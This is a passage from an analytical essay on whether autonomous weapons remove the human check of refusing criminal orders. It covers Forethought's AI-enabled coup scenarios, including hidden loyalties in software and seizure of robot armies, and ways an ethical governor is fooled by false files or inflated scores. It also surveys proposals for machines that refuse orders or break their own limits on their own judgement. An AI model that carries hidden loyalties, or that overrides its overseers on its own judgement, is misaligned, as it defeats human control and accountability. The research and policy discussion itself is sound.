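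Knowing the rule seems necessary for refusal, but its effect seems weak. Most American troops can state the duty to refuse, and most of the fighters the Red Cross interviewed knew that they should spare civilians. Clarity about the particular order probably helps more. In Milgram's experiment, participants stopped almost at once when two experimenters disagreed in front of them, because the disagreement showed that going on was a choice. Lawyers inside the Pentagon also disagreed about the boats, but a crew that heard only the final approval would not have heard that disagreement. Letting a unit's own legal adviser state his objections to the people who must fire might produce more refusals than more teaching on the laws of war, though it would also produce some refusals of lawful orders.

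The effect of punishment is harder to judge, because no study has varied the punishment for refusing a criminal order and measured how many people refuse. Kitterman's cases and the offer at Józefów suggest that the threat of formal punishment explains less than people who obeyed have claimed. Removing it would still help those already inclined to refuse, such as Buchmann, who needed a commander willing to find him other work. But most of Trapp's men took part in the shooting even though they faced no punishment for refusing, only the opinion of the men next to them.

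## Would autonomous weapons remove a check on atrocity?

Autonomous weapons would weaken the check on crimes that commanders order, because the machines armies use today do not refuse orders. But these weapons might also prevent some of the crimes that soldiers commit without orders, out of rage, fear or revenge. Opponents of the weapons tend to focus on ordered crimes and supporters on unordered ones, so they often don't address each other's arguments.

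### Many hands

The argument that machines would remove a check has five steps:

1. A large atrocity needs the cooperation of many people.
2. Some of them may withhold it by refusing, abstaining, intervening or reporting.
3. When enough people do this, or one person in the right position, fewer victims die.
4. A machine does not withhold its cooperation.
5. An army that replaces soldiers with machines therefore has fewer people who could stop a criminal order before it reaches the victims.

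The first three steps describe a distributed check, in which a crime is restrained because it needs many people's cooperation and any of them may withhold it. This can deter a commander from ordering a massacre even when nobody has refused, because he does not know which of his men would refuse or whom they would tell. Helmut Patzig needed his officers' help to fire on the lifeboats of the *Llandovery Castle*, but with an autonomous gun he could have sent the officers below with the rest of the crew.

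Human Rights Watch, which helped found the international campaign against autonomous weapons, made an early version of this argument in *Losing Humanity* (2012). It warned that dictators could use emotionless robots to crush their own people without fearing that their troops might turn on them. In his 2013 report for the United Nations, Christof Heyns questioned whether robots could tell legal orders from illegal ones. He also wrote that soldiers bring "a capacity for depravity" to war but sometimes show grace and compassion. He argued that machines built only to meet the legal minimum expected of soldiers will never exceed it. In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that a machine that cannot make moral judgements cannot resist an immoral order as a soldier might.

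Amnesty International belongs to the same campaign but has stressed other dangers. It argued in *Ban killer robots before their use in policing puts lives at risk* (2015) that police robots would kill unlawfully and use excessive force. Amnesty International (2024) added that using autonomous weapons in law enforcement raises "ultimately unresolvable" problems with human rights law, as well as questions about dignity and who answers for unlawful acts.

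Several of these writers speak of compassion, which is different from refusal. The philosopher Michael Walzer tells of British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War who saw a German enjoying the spring weather in full view of their guns. They scared him away instead of shooting him, and their sergeant complained that the German would now tell his friends where their trenches were. The law allowed them to kill him, so sparing him was an act of mercy and not a refusal to commit a crime. The distributed check concerns acts that the law forbids, and it does not require soldiers to be kind, since a soldier who refuses to shoot prisoners because he is afraid of prison protects them as well as one who pities them.

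The legal scholar Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, objects that the argument from compassion is based on an old kind of war, in which a soldier looks his victim in the eye. A bombardier at 25,000 feet sees nobody, and neither does a crew firing rockets at a target 50 miles away. A drone pilot on another continent sees smudges on a screen. This is a good objection to the first two steps of the argument. Armies began reducing the number of people needed to carry out a massacre, and how much those people see, long before anyone built an autonomous weapon.

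Automation would therefore weaken this check more in some jobs than in others. An artillery crew who know only a set of coordinates can seldom recognise a criminal order, so an army that automates their gun loses little of the check. Infantrymen, prison guards and riot police stand close enough to the people they might harm to see who is unarmed. Replacing them would remove most of the people who have been able to refuse. Present autonomous weapons are mainly missiles, drones and air-defence guns rather than replacements for these people, but a drone that chooses its own target may replace a pilot who would have watched that target through a camera until the strike.

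### Twenty soldiers and twenty machines

To illustrate the check with invented numbers, suppose a commander orders 20 soldiers to commit a massacre, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The probability that all of them obey is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so at least one soldier refuses about 64 per cent of the time. If the massacre needs at least 15 people, six refusals would stop it, and six or more soldiers would refuse only about once in 3,000 such orders. If ten willing men are enough, as they were at My Khe, at least eleven must refuse, which would happen about once in two billion orders.

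On these assumptions, somebody usually refuses and the massacre almost always goes ahead. A lone refuser may still matter if he flies the only helicopter or later talks to an investigator, but he will rarely stop the killing just by refusing to take part.

Real soldiers tend to follow their comrades rather than decide independently. Suppose that in nine units out of ten each soldier refuses with a probability of 1 per cent, while in the tenth, where a respected sergeant has perhaps objected aloud, each refuses with a probability of 41 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent, but at least one soldier refuses in only 26 per cent of units. Six or more refuse in 9 per cent, about 270 times as often as when soldiers decide independently. Influence among soldiers therefore makes a unit less likely to have any refusals, but makes refusal much more effective when it happens, because more soldiers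 refuse together.

If 20 machines running the same software receive the same order and the same sensor data, either all of them refuse or all of them comply.

| Invented case | At least one refuses | Six or more refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 20 soldiers who decide independently | 64% | 0.03% |
| 20 soldiers who influence one another | 26% | 9% |
| 20 identical machines that refuse one criminal order in 20 | 5% | 5% |
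| 20 identical machines that never refuse | 0% | 0% |

Current weapons belong in the bottom row. But if engineers could build machines that refused even one criminal order in 20, they would stop far more massacres than 20 soldiers who each decided independently. This gives some support to improving the machines rather than banning them.

The arithmetic makes the machines look better than they are, though, because it assumes that the commander gives his order once and accepts the answer. He could try the order on one machine in a hangar, change the wording or the map until the machine accepted it, and then send it to all 20. He could not rehearse a massacre with his platoon this way without revealing his plan. If the machines comply, there is also no uneasy participant who might write to a newspaper a year later. And a programming error that makes one machine attack a village would make the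 others attack it too, whereas 20 soldiers have different consciences, some better than others.

### Force against a state's own people

Refusals are most dangerous to a government when it orders troops to act against its own citizens. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, and by most accounts officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the parliament building where the opposition had gathered. The coup collapsed on its third day. General Xu's refusal in Beijing two years earlier had not stopped the operation there, because his superiors could replace him.

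*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, applies the argument to a time when machines could do everything a soldier does. Forethought observes that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who all have some power to refuse, and that human reluctance to follow illegal orders has been "a crucial check on power". Soldiers in established democracies rarely join coups, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A leader with an army of obedient robots would not need to persuade soldiers to join. A general strike would not threaten him much either if machines could do the strikers' jobs.

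Forethought describes several ways this could happen. In the simplest, a government facing a military rival buys robots in a hurry, and the president insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. In other scenarios, the head of an AI company hides a loyalty to himself in the software, a small group with better hacking tools takes over the army's existing robots, or somebody with automated factories secretly builds a new force. The plotters would not need to control every weapon. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep the rest of the army from intervening, so a partly automated army could be enough.

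Soldiers and officials can also obstruct an order without defying it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces people in government, nobody will remain to refuse unlawful orders or to "slow-roll" them by carrying them out as slowly as possible. Companies that supply the AI may not notice the abuse, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data about how officials use it.

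These scenarios depend on AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and on robots that can fully replace infantry. Forethought says that many researchers think this is plausible within five or ten years, but that people disagree widely. A government could turn simpler weapons on a crowd without these advances. A few operators with armed drones could disperse a demonstration that would otherwise take hundreds of police officers. Human Rights Watch considers the use of autonomous weapons incompatible with the right to peaceful assembly.

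Obedient machines would make some coups harder. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, many of which began with colonels whose troops followed them against the lawful government. A colonel could not win over machines that took orders only from that government. Heyns repeats the remark that robots do not stage coups. But their obedience would not protect citizens from their own president, which is Forethought's concern.

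It mainly proposes spreading control over military machines among several people, so that nobody commands enough of the machines to seize power. Large operations might require the agreement of several senior officers, and judges might have a veto. Governments should also buy from more than one developer, so that a single hidden loyalty or software flaw would not affect the whole force. These measures would rebuild the distributed check with officials in place of soldiers. This check would be more fragile, because a president can quickly replace five generals but not 50,000 conscripts. However, the officials would have more time and better information than a rifleman, and they could consult a lawyer.

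### Rage, fear and revenge

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that human soldiers set a low standard for machines to meet. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he wrote that engineers can design robots without the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement. He relied partly on the US Army's 2006 survey in Iraq, which linked anger to the mistreatment of noncombatants. A robot has no comrades to avenge and no life to protect, so an army can set it to approach a suspicious figure and hold its fire until somebody shoots at it, while a frightened soldier might fire first. Even Heyns accepts much of this, writing that robots typically would not act out of revenge, panic or spite, and that they do not rape.

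Arkin also suggested that robots serving alongside soldiers could record what the soldiers did and report violations, and that their presence alone might improve the soldiers' behaviour. If this worked, machines would take over reporting, the part of the check that soldiers perform worst. Nobody in either company reported the killings at Son My, and barely half the soldiers in the 2006 survey said they would report a comrade for harming a civilian. But a recording helps only if somebody outside the unit receives it. Major General Koster, who cancelled the order to go back and count the dead at My Lai, could also have cancelled a review of the robots' video.

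Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the laws of war, replied to Human Rights Watch in 2013 that emotions can unleash the worst in people as well as restrain them, citing Rwanda and the Balkans among his examples. These examples fit his argument poorly because, although hatred and fear moved many of the killers, leaders organised much of the killing. In Rwanda they distributed weapons and broadcast instructions by radio, and at Srebrenica officers arranged the buses, the guards and the firing squads. Leaders like these would have had no reason to buy machines that spared civilians.

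Heller makes the fullest reply. He points out that compassion cannot prevent mistakes, which kill far more civilians than deliberate crimes. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another of 50 per cent for Afghanistan alone. If machines eventually identified targets better than tired and frightened people, they could save more civilians than refusals ever have. He expects this to happen as sensors and software improve.

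Heller argues that engineers might program an autonomous weapon never to attack anyone it had identified as a civilian, even if its operator ordered it to. Soldiers can disobey illegal orders, but he thinks they are far more likely to obey them. As evidence, he cites 20 conflicts listed by a research project on mass killing. In each, armed forces or groups were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year.

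The list shows that the human check often fails, but it cannot show how often the check succeeds, because a massacre that a platoon commander quietly prevented does not appear on any list. Heller also compares actual soldiers, with all their faults, with a machine that a law-abiding government has programmed well. If so many commanders order the killing of civilians, many buyers of autonomous weapons will be commanders of this kind. They could leave out the restrictions that Heller has in mind or have them removed, a problem he does not answer.

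### Crimes on orders and crimes of indiscipline

In March 2006 a group of American soldiers left their checkpoint near Mahmudiyah in Iraq, raped a 14-year-old girl, and murdered her, her parents and her younger sister. No officer had ordered it, and the soldiers hid it from their superiors. This was a crime of indiscipline, and a robot at the checkpoint would not have committed it. Soldiers who loot, torture prisoners for amusement or shoot into houses after losing a friend commit the same kind of crime. The replies of Arkin, Schmitt and Heller are strong for such crimes, because replacing the soldiers removes the people who might commit them.

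When crimes are ordered, the effect is reversed. Most of the officers who received the curfew order around Kafr Qasim did not carry it out, and their judgement saved lives. A machine set to fire on anything moving after five o'clock would have carried out the order in every village.

Many massacres include both crimes that were ordered and crimes that soldiers committed on their own initiative. Captain Medina gave his company a criminal plan and a motive of revenge, and some of the soldiers at Son My also committed rapes that the plan had not mentioned. If he had commanded machines, the rapes would not have happened, but the killing would have continued until he or somebody above him stopped it. Soldiers in at least the 2nd Platoon also stopped when told to, so obedience would have helped the villagers once an officer chose to order a halt.

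Commanders tolerate some crimes that they neither order nor try to prevent. A commander may say nothing about prisoners and let his men understand that he does not want any. Autonomous weapons would make this harder, because somebody has to enter a target profile before the weapon will attack. Medina's superiors never wrote down what should happen to civilians who stayed at home, but a technician setting up a weapon would have to enter some instruction about them. Heller expects that when a person deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to commit a crime, some trace of the order or the programming will remain in the machine.

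A criminal setting in an autonomous weapon may look much more innocent than a criminal order. Any soldier would recognize "Shoot everyone in the village" as criminal, while "engage adult males within the perimeter" could pass for a technical description of the enemy. The engineer who types it may never see the village, and may not know that the army has declared the perimeter empty of civilians without checking.

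The kind of crime that kills more people probably differs from army to army. A state with strict discipline and working courts should worry mainly about mistakes and indiscipline, and may benefit from Arkin's robots. Under a government that plans massacres, soldiers' unreliability is one of the few protections victims have. Treaties and export markets do not distinguish well between these two kinds of government, and a weapon bought by the first can pass to the second after an election or a coup.

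### A hundred targets a day

Machines replace people gradually. In many armies, software already proposes targets and an officer approves them, so a person can still refuse. Whether the officer could recognise a crime depends on what he sees and how much time he has to decide.

Arab News reports that Israel has used several such systems in Gaza, including Habsora (or Gospel), Lavender, Fire Factory and Where's Daddy. They search surveillance feeds, communications data and existing databases to propose targets, munitions and schedules. Analysts who once produced about 50 targets a year reportedly began producing as many as 100 a day, more than 700 times the earlier rate.

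The most detailed account of how officers checked these proposals comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six intelligence officers for *+972 Magazine* in 2024. They said Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinian men as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and described himself as a stamp of approval. According to Abraham's sources, the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong about one time in ten. They also said the army for a time allowed the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior militant. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target themselves.

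The officers were anonymous, and no outsider has been able to inspect the system, so the account could be wrong in important details. If it is right, an officer could hardly have recognised an unlawful attack among the 100 proposals in front of him. He would have known that about ten of the men were probably not militants, but not which ten, so each approval would have looked like an attack on a probable fighter. With twenty seconds, a name and a voice recording, he would have had far less basis for doubt than Stanislav Petrov, who had minutes to judge the missile warning and knew enough to question it.

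But he could have recognised something wrong in the procedure. Anyone who reads a rule permitting 20 civilian deaths for one junior fighter can see the problem with it, and a known error rate of one in ten is a reason to check more carefully. A soldier in that office would have had to refuse the whole job before any particular victim was in view, much as Major Pfaff refused to work on his software project. That is harder than refusing to shoot a prisoner, and harder to defend before a court martial. Abraham's six sources instead reported what they had seen. If the army had also automated the approvals, fewer people would have been there to tell him.

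Even less is known about the American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, which killed at least 168 people, most of them children, during the war in 2026. Arab News reports that by mid-September the United States had not disclosed whether AI played any part in it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to process data and had reduced some work from hours or days to seconds. He also said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

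Nobody can fairly blame either the machine or the human approval without knowing whether software proposed the school as a target, or what the person who approved the strike could see. The two possible explanations would support different sides of the argument. If software proposed the target and an officer accepted it, human approval failed to catch the error. If people chose it unaided, Minab is another example of the human mistakes that Heller wants machines to reduce. And if everyone involved believed the building was military, somebody should have checked the target, but there was no manifestly unlawful order to refuse.

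Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI helps to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Heyns had similarly argued that if a fully autonomous weapon decides in a tiny fraction of a second, using data that its supervisor cannot see, the supervisor can override it only in theory.

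Approving a target may also feel less like killing than pulling a trigger does. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Arab News that humans will still be responsible for mistakes but that AI will obscure their feeling of responsibility. She said this can make them more willing to use force. Milgram's participants likewise resisted less when somebody else pressed the switches.

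Because human approval is a weak check, Heller would largely replace supervision of each attack with human certification of the weapon beforehand, an idea he takes from the engineer M. L. Cummings. Programmers and testers work away from the battlefield, without noise, fear or time pressure, so they should make fewer errors than an officer with 20 seconds to decide. This argument is persuasive for mistakes, because certification could show that a drone reliably tells a tank from a bus, and testers could refuse to approve one that did not. But certification would not reveal that someone planned to use the drone against a column of refugees six months later.

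Engineers, like soldiers, can refuse to work, and some have. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's part in Project Maven, an American military programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and Google let its contract expire. Other companies continued the work. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which now helps the US military identify targets, and NATO acquired its own version in 2025. The engineers' refusal had the same weakness as General Xu's, because their government could find a replacement.

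### Who is liable when a machine carries out the order?

Suppose a commander wants to kill the people in a refugee camp and has autonomous drones that will attack any group of human figures. If he launches them himself, he is as guilty as if he had used a rifle. If he orders an operator to launch them and the operator knows what the target is, both are guilty, because the order is manifestly unlawful. If the commander lies and says that the camp is an enemy barracks, he alone is guilty, as long as the operator believed him and had no obvious reason to doubt him. In all these cases, the use of autonomous drones makes little difference to who is legally guilty.

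The difficult cases are those in which nobody intended the result. Suppose drones sent to attack soldiers kill a group of policemen instead, because the software confuses the uniforms. An officer who had no idea this could happen has committed no war crime. Heller suggests that a programmer who knew about the fault might still be guilty of aiding and abetting one. That could be hard to prove, since an accomplice normally helps somebody else commit a crime, and the officer has not committed any. The Rome Statute also generally requires intent and knowledge, while customary law sometimes accepts recklessness, meaning the accused was aware of the risk and took it.

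If an autonomous weapon makes an error that not even its programmer foresaw, nobody is criminally responsible. Human Rights Watch and other critics call this an accountability gap. Heller replies that the same gap exists for soldiers. A gunner who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank commits no war crime, even if he was grossly careless, and neither does a bombardier when wind carries his bombs into a town. For Heller the question is whether machines will make such errors more often than people do. He is right about the criminal law, but machines raise a further concern because one fault may recur in every drone of the same model before anyone detects it. Heller notes that after the first known case, an operator who kept using the weapon could hardly claim to have been unaware of the risk.

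Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is also liable if he knew or should have known that forces under his control were committing crimes and did not take the steps within his power to prevent or punish them. Most lawyers agree that this does not apply to machines as subordinates, since a machine does not commit crimes and cannot be punished. It does apply to the people who operate them. Schmitt holds that a colonel is liable in the ordinary way if he learns that a sergeant has programmed his drones to attack civilians and does nothing.

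Prosecutors might struggle to establish which of many people entered the criminal setting. Heller cites a Yugoslavia tribunal judgment that reduces this problem. In the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, the judges held that a prosecutor need not name the people who committed the crimes, so long as he can show that they belonged to a unit under the commander's control. The same reasoning could apply to the managers of a company whose programmers were responsible. Heyns questioned whether commanders would understand the software well enough for courts to hold them liable. The remedies he considered included assigning responsibility for each weapon in advance and recording every lethal attack for later review.

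In *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, the Australian legal scholar Walker-Munro concludes that soldiers who work with such systems still have a duty to disobey, but that the duty takes a new form. They must learn how the machine interprets information and reaches its recommendations. Before acting on its advice, they must also be able to take reasonable steps to confirm it, for example by comparing it with satellite images or reports from people on the ground. He warns that a machine that has been reliable may still be wrong the next time. The same applies outside combat, as when a system wrongly advises a rescue team that nobody remains in a flooded area.

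Australian law gives this advice some force. Its military discipline statute excuses a soldier who obeyed an unlawful order only if he did not know it was unlawful and "could not reasonably be expected to have known". This is close to the reasonableness test Mark Osiel proposed. An officer who approved targets at 20 seconds each might therefore have to explain why he never asked for more time. He could answer, with some justification, that his superiors had set the pace and that checking each proposal properly would have brought the system to a halt. In that case, the people who designed the procedure have not met Walker-Munro's conditions, and they are more to blame than the officer.

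Punishing the right person afterwards would not replace the check that soldiers provide at the time. The prospect of a trial gives every participant in an ordered massacre a reason to hold back, even if he feels no pity. Machines cannot be deterred this way, so the threat of prosecution can deter only the people still involved, and the most important of them may be a commander who expects to win the war and appoint the judges. If drones had enforced the curfew at Kafr Qasim, fear of prosecution could have restrained only the officers who gave the order and whoever launched the drones, because no soldier would have been at the village entrance to hold back when the farmers came home.

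## Could a machine be designed to refuse an unlawful command?

Engineers can build a machine that refuses some unlawful commands, and a few research groups have done so in simulations or with small robots. Their designs work best when the machine's own sensors can detect what makes an order criminal. They fail when someone gives the machine false information, or when the people who want the crime committed also control the machine's rules. Nobody has yet shown that such a design works in combat.

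### Arkin's ethical governor

In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who thinks machines could behave better than soldiers, designed an "ethical governor" with colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The US Army's research office paid for the work. The governor is named after the device James Watt fitted to steam engines to limit their speed. It is software that sits between a weapon's control system and the parts that aim and fire. It tests each attack the control system proposes against a set of constraints, then passes it on or blocks it.

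Each constraint is a short record that contains a legal source, an explanation in plain English and a condition that a computer can test. For example, the condition for the rule protecting cultural property is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". "Discriminated" means the software has identified the target with enough confidence. If both parts of the condition are true, the rule forbids the attack.

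Prohibitions like this one come mainly from the laws of war and stay in the machine's long-term memory from one mission to the next. Other constraints, which Arkin calls obligations, require an attack, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". They come from the rules of engagement, an army's own instructions about when its forces may fire, and operators load them for a particular mission.

The governor works in five steps:

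1. The software classifies a possible target, for instance as a combatant or a noncombatant, and attaches a level of confidence. If the confidence is below a threshold set before the mission, the weapon does not fire.
2. It turns what it knows into statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area".
3. It tests every prohibition against these statements. A single prohibition that applies blocks the attack.
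4. It tests the obligations. At least one must apply, or the weapon does not fire.
5. It searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to bystanders. If the harm is still too great for the importance of the target, it blocks the attack.

The fourth step makes the governor stricter than the law, which lets soldiers attack many targets that nobody has ordered them to attack.

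Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone whose control system proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy fighters had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. American forces had declined to bomb a similar Taliban gathering in 2006. In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The software found a release point from which a bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

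These tests showed that the logic worked, but not that a drone could recognise a cemetery or a taxi in the confusion of battle. The team said it was assuming that this would become possible.

Nobody gave the simulated drone an unlawful order either. An order such as "attack everyone in the compound" would probably enter the system as a new obligation. It could not cause an attack by itself, because an obligation cannot cancel a prohibition. A commander who wanted a massacre would also have to remove the prohibition or feed the sensors false data.

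### The responsibility advisor

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) asked whether a military robot has a responsibility to refuse an unethical order, and answered "an unequivocal yes". They accepted that the robot might not understand what was wrong with the order, and wrote that responsibility would then return to the people who designed, deployed and commanded it.

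To make those people aware of this, they built a second component, the responsibility advisor. Before a mission, the operator enters his name, military number and date of training, and picks a mission that his commander has already approved. The advisor then shows him each obligation in plain language, followed by news stories about similar cases, and he has to tick a box for each. Next it lists any prohibitions that have changed since his training. Finally, he types his name to accept responsibility. During the mission, the system has to explain its refusals, and the design allows a human override.

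One test of the advisor involved something close to a manifestly unlawful order. It was based on a video in which an American helicopter fires on three men planting a bomb, killing two and wounding the third, and someone then instructs the pilot to kill the wounded man. An experimenter played an untrained operator planning a similar mission for a drone. Arkin and colleagues report that the advisor correctly informed him of his duties towards prisoners and under the laws of war. The test showed that the advisor displayed the right text, but it did not examine whether the drone would have noticed that the man was wounded or whether the text would have changed anyone's mind. The team described the advisor's constraints as a proof of concept that did not capture everything a battlefield would require.

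Arkin later told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers on such projects get little or no feedback after they hand in their work, and that he did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use the system.

### Three orders for the governor

Suppose a commander orders an armed drone with an ethical governor to shoot six prisoners in a yard. The drone has to recognize that they are people, that they were enemy fighters, and that they have surrendered. Their raised hands, the rifles on the ground and the guards around them are evidence of this. The governor then needs almost no judgment, because its program treats a fighter who has surrendered or been wounded as a noncombatant. Whatever the commander's reasons, it blocks the attack and signals friendly forces to take him prisoner.

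The drone could fail to perceive the surrender. A prohibition applies only if the software has produced the statement that triggers it. If the camera identifies six enemy fighters with high confidence but misses their raised hands, the software produces no statement about surrender, and the governor does not forbid the attack. A soldier in the yard would see at once that the men had surrendered, although he might still shoot them. A designer could instead require positive evidence that a target is still fighting. The drone would then spare more prisoners, but it would also refuse many lawful attacks on soldiers who were asleep or driving lorries.

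The second order is to destroy an enemy vehicle with two children standing 30 feet away. The drone has to identify the vehicle, detect the children and predict how far the blast will reach. It also has to weigh the military gain against the harm, and the governor uses a table to do this. The commander's side gives each target a score for military necessity from 1 to 5. A score of 1 allows no harm to civilians, 2 allows low harm, 3 and 4 allow medium harm, and 5 allows high harm.

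In the prototype's invented figures, a laser-guided bomb harms civilians up to 2,000 feet away and a Hellfire missile only up to 20 feet away. The software tries the most effective weapon first. With a score of 1, it would reject the bomb because no release point could spare the children, then allow the missile because the children are outside the 20-foot circle. A real Hellfire can kill people farther away than that, so the children's lives would depend on whoever entered the figures. With a score of 5, the software would accept the bomb and stop searching, even though the missile might have spared the children.

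The program also searches through weapons and release points but not times, whereas a pilot who saw the children might circle for two minutes until they had gone. An engineer could add waiting to the search fairly easily. The score would be much harder to justify, because officers disagree about how many deaths a target is worth and a machine has no better source for the answer than they do. A commander who wanted the attack to go ahead could enter a 5.

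In the third case, an intelligence officer has falsified a file to list a family's house as an enemy barracks. The drone's camera shows only a building, so the governor relies on the file to identify it. The obligation to attack barracks therefore applies, and no prohibition prevents the attack. If the file also lists no civilians nearby, the estimate of harm is low. The governor permits the attack, and its log records that every rule was satisfied.

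An artillery crew would also fire, and the law generally allows this when soldiers reasonably believe false information. Both the crew and the governor reason correctly from a false premise. They need another source of information to correct it, since better rules or a stronger conscience would not. A drone circling the house might detect washing on a line or children in the yard, and software could check who added the entry to the file, when, and on what evidence. Few gunners could make these checks in the time available. But the forger may be the officer whose approval the software relies on, and a machine that rejected every file it could not confirm would refuse many lawful orders.

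### Robots that question commands

Arkin's governor checks attacks, wherever the idea for them came from. Other researchers have studied how a robot should respond to a person who tells it to do something. In 2015 Briggs and Scheutz, in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, described a robot at Tufts University that could reject a spoken command and explain why. It went through five checks:

- *Knowledge.* Does the robot know how to do the task?
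- *Capacity.* Is it physically able to?
- *Priority and timing.* Can it do the task now, given its other goals?
- *Role.* Does the speaker have the authority to require this of it?
- *Permissibility.* Would the task break any rule the robot has to follow?

A manifestly unlawful order from a captain would pass the fourth check and fail the fifth. The two checks are separate because a legitimate superior can give a criminal order, and a machine that only verified his identity would obey it.

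In a demonstration, a person told a small robot standing on a table to walk forward. It refused because there was no support ahead. The person then promised to catch it, and the robot walked off the edge. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* observes that refusing in order to protect itself reverses the priority of two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put obedience before a robot's survival. For a weapon, it is more worrying that a spoken promise was enough to change the robot's answer, because a commander could just as easily promise that a village was empty.

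A robot may also have to work out what a harmless-sounding command would lead to. In Robohub's *Why robots need to be able to say no*, Scheutz considers a kitchen robot that would stab a chef if it walked forward with a knife. If it cannot go around him, it has to stop or leave the knife where it is. Criminal orders, too, often begin with acts that are lawful in themselves. At My Lai, soldiers gathered villagers into groups before shooting them.

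Trainers call it intelligent disobedience when a guide dog refuses to lead its blind owner into traffic. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) proposes that a machine should interpret a command, infer the plan behind it, and check whether that plan conflicts with the machine's standing goals. If it does, the machine can ask a question, suggest an alternative or, if necessary, refuse. A guide robot might reject a turn that is safe in itself because the route leads to a crossing its owner cannot manage. A military robot with the same ability might refuse to herd villagers towards a ditch.

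Mirsky also sets out six levels of autonomy, with a form of disobedience for each:

| Level | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | A factory arm stops because its motor is faulty; this only looks like disobedience |
| 1. Support | A grammar checker corrects a serious error in a legal document after the user dismissed the correction |
| 2. Occasional autonomy | A robot vacuum cleaner refuses to go on because a small animal is in its path |
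| 3. Limited autonomy | A surgical robot interrupts a surgeon's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding |
| 4. Full autonomy within constraints | A warehouse robot enters a forbidden zone in an emergency |
| 5. Full autonomy | A farm-management system switches to a crop outside its original mission |

A weapon needs only level 2 to refuse to shoot prisoners. An army could build a drone that can hold its fire but cannot choose a target outside its mission. This is reassuring, because people who hear about disobedient weapons may imagine level 4, at which a machine breaks its own limits when it judges that it has a good reason.

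Mirsky advises starting with machines whose goals are fully aligned with those of the people they work with, such as guide robots, before moving to areas like law enforcement. A robot that stops a blind man from walking in front of a car serves his purpose, whereas one that refused a commander's order to kill prisoners would oppose the commander's. The methods of this research therefore fit mistaken orders better than criminal ones.

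Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, point out that building a machine that ignores people is easy, but working out when it should consider refusing, and having it give reasons a person can examine, is hard. They describe three approaches to refusal. The machine can refuse a fixed list of commands. It can run a series of checks whenever something about a command, such as a possible breach of a rule, passes a threshold. Or it can learn from experience which commands to check.

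A fixed list of plainly criminal acts is a better safeguard against manifestly unlawful orders than Slavkovik and colleagues suggest when they call the approach simple but not very robust. The list is short and changes little, and testers can try each item before the weapon leaves the factory. But a commander will describe the crime as something else. Checks based on the command's likely result, rather than its wording, would be harder to avoid.

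### Robot rules of engagement

Grimal and Pollard want military machines to refuse many more orders than the law requires soldiers to refuse. They imagine a future artificial intelligence in a physical body that would continuously assess each order, verifying the target and recalculating whether the attack was proportionate. It would also look for signs that the order was driven by human flaws such as revenge or self-preservation. The machine should reject even a lawful order if it rested on a human error. They call the resulting tests "robot rules of engagement".

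Several independent systems would run these tests, each making only one calculation, and the machine would combine the results. Dividing the work lets investigators find out which test failed, and it means one false reading need not decide the outcome. Stanislav Petrov likewise looked for confirmation from radar before believing a satellite warning. The scheme has been applied to four scenarios about launching nuclear weapons, chosen as the most extreme setting.

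Grimal and Pollard assume that future machines will have enough decision-making ability for people to consider them "conscious", at least at first sight. They acknowledge that this raises a much wider philosophical debate, but little in their scheme seems to require consciousness. Software can compare a target with a satellite image without experiencing anything, and an aircraft's controls already limit what a pilot can do. The test for revenge comes closest to needing a mind, since it involves judging another person's motives. It is also the least convincing part, because an officer's anger doesn't determine whether the order is lawful.

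They compare robot refusal to an anti-stall system, which lowers an aircraft's nose when a pilot has raised it too far. They admit in a footnote that a faulty system of this kind led to the grounding of the Boeing 737 Max in 2019. Two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people, after software acted on a wrong sensor reading and pilots could not correct it in time. A weapon that refuses by mistake usually does less direct damage because it holds its fire, but soldiers waiting for it to destroy a tank might die.

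They also argue that commanders will one day have to use such machines to meet their duty to take precautions, and will have to respect the machines' refusals. This may be right if the machines prove more accurate than officers, but nobody has yet shown that they would be.

### AI agents that follow the law

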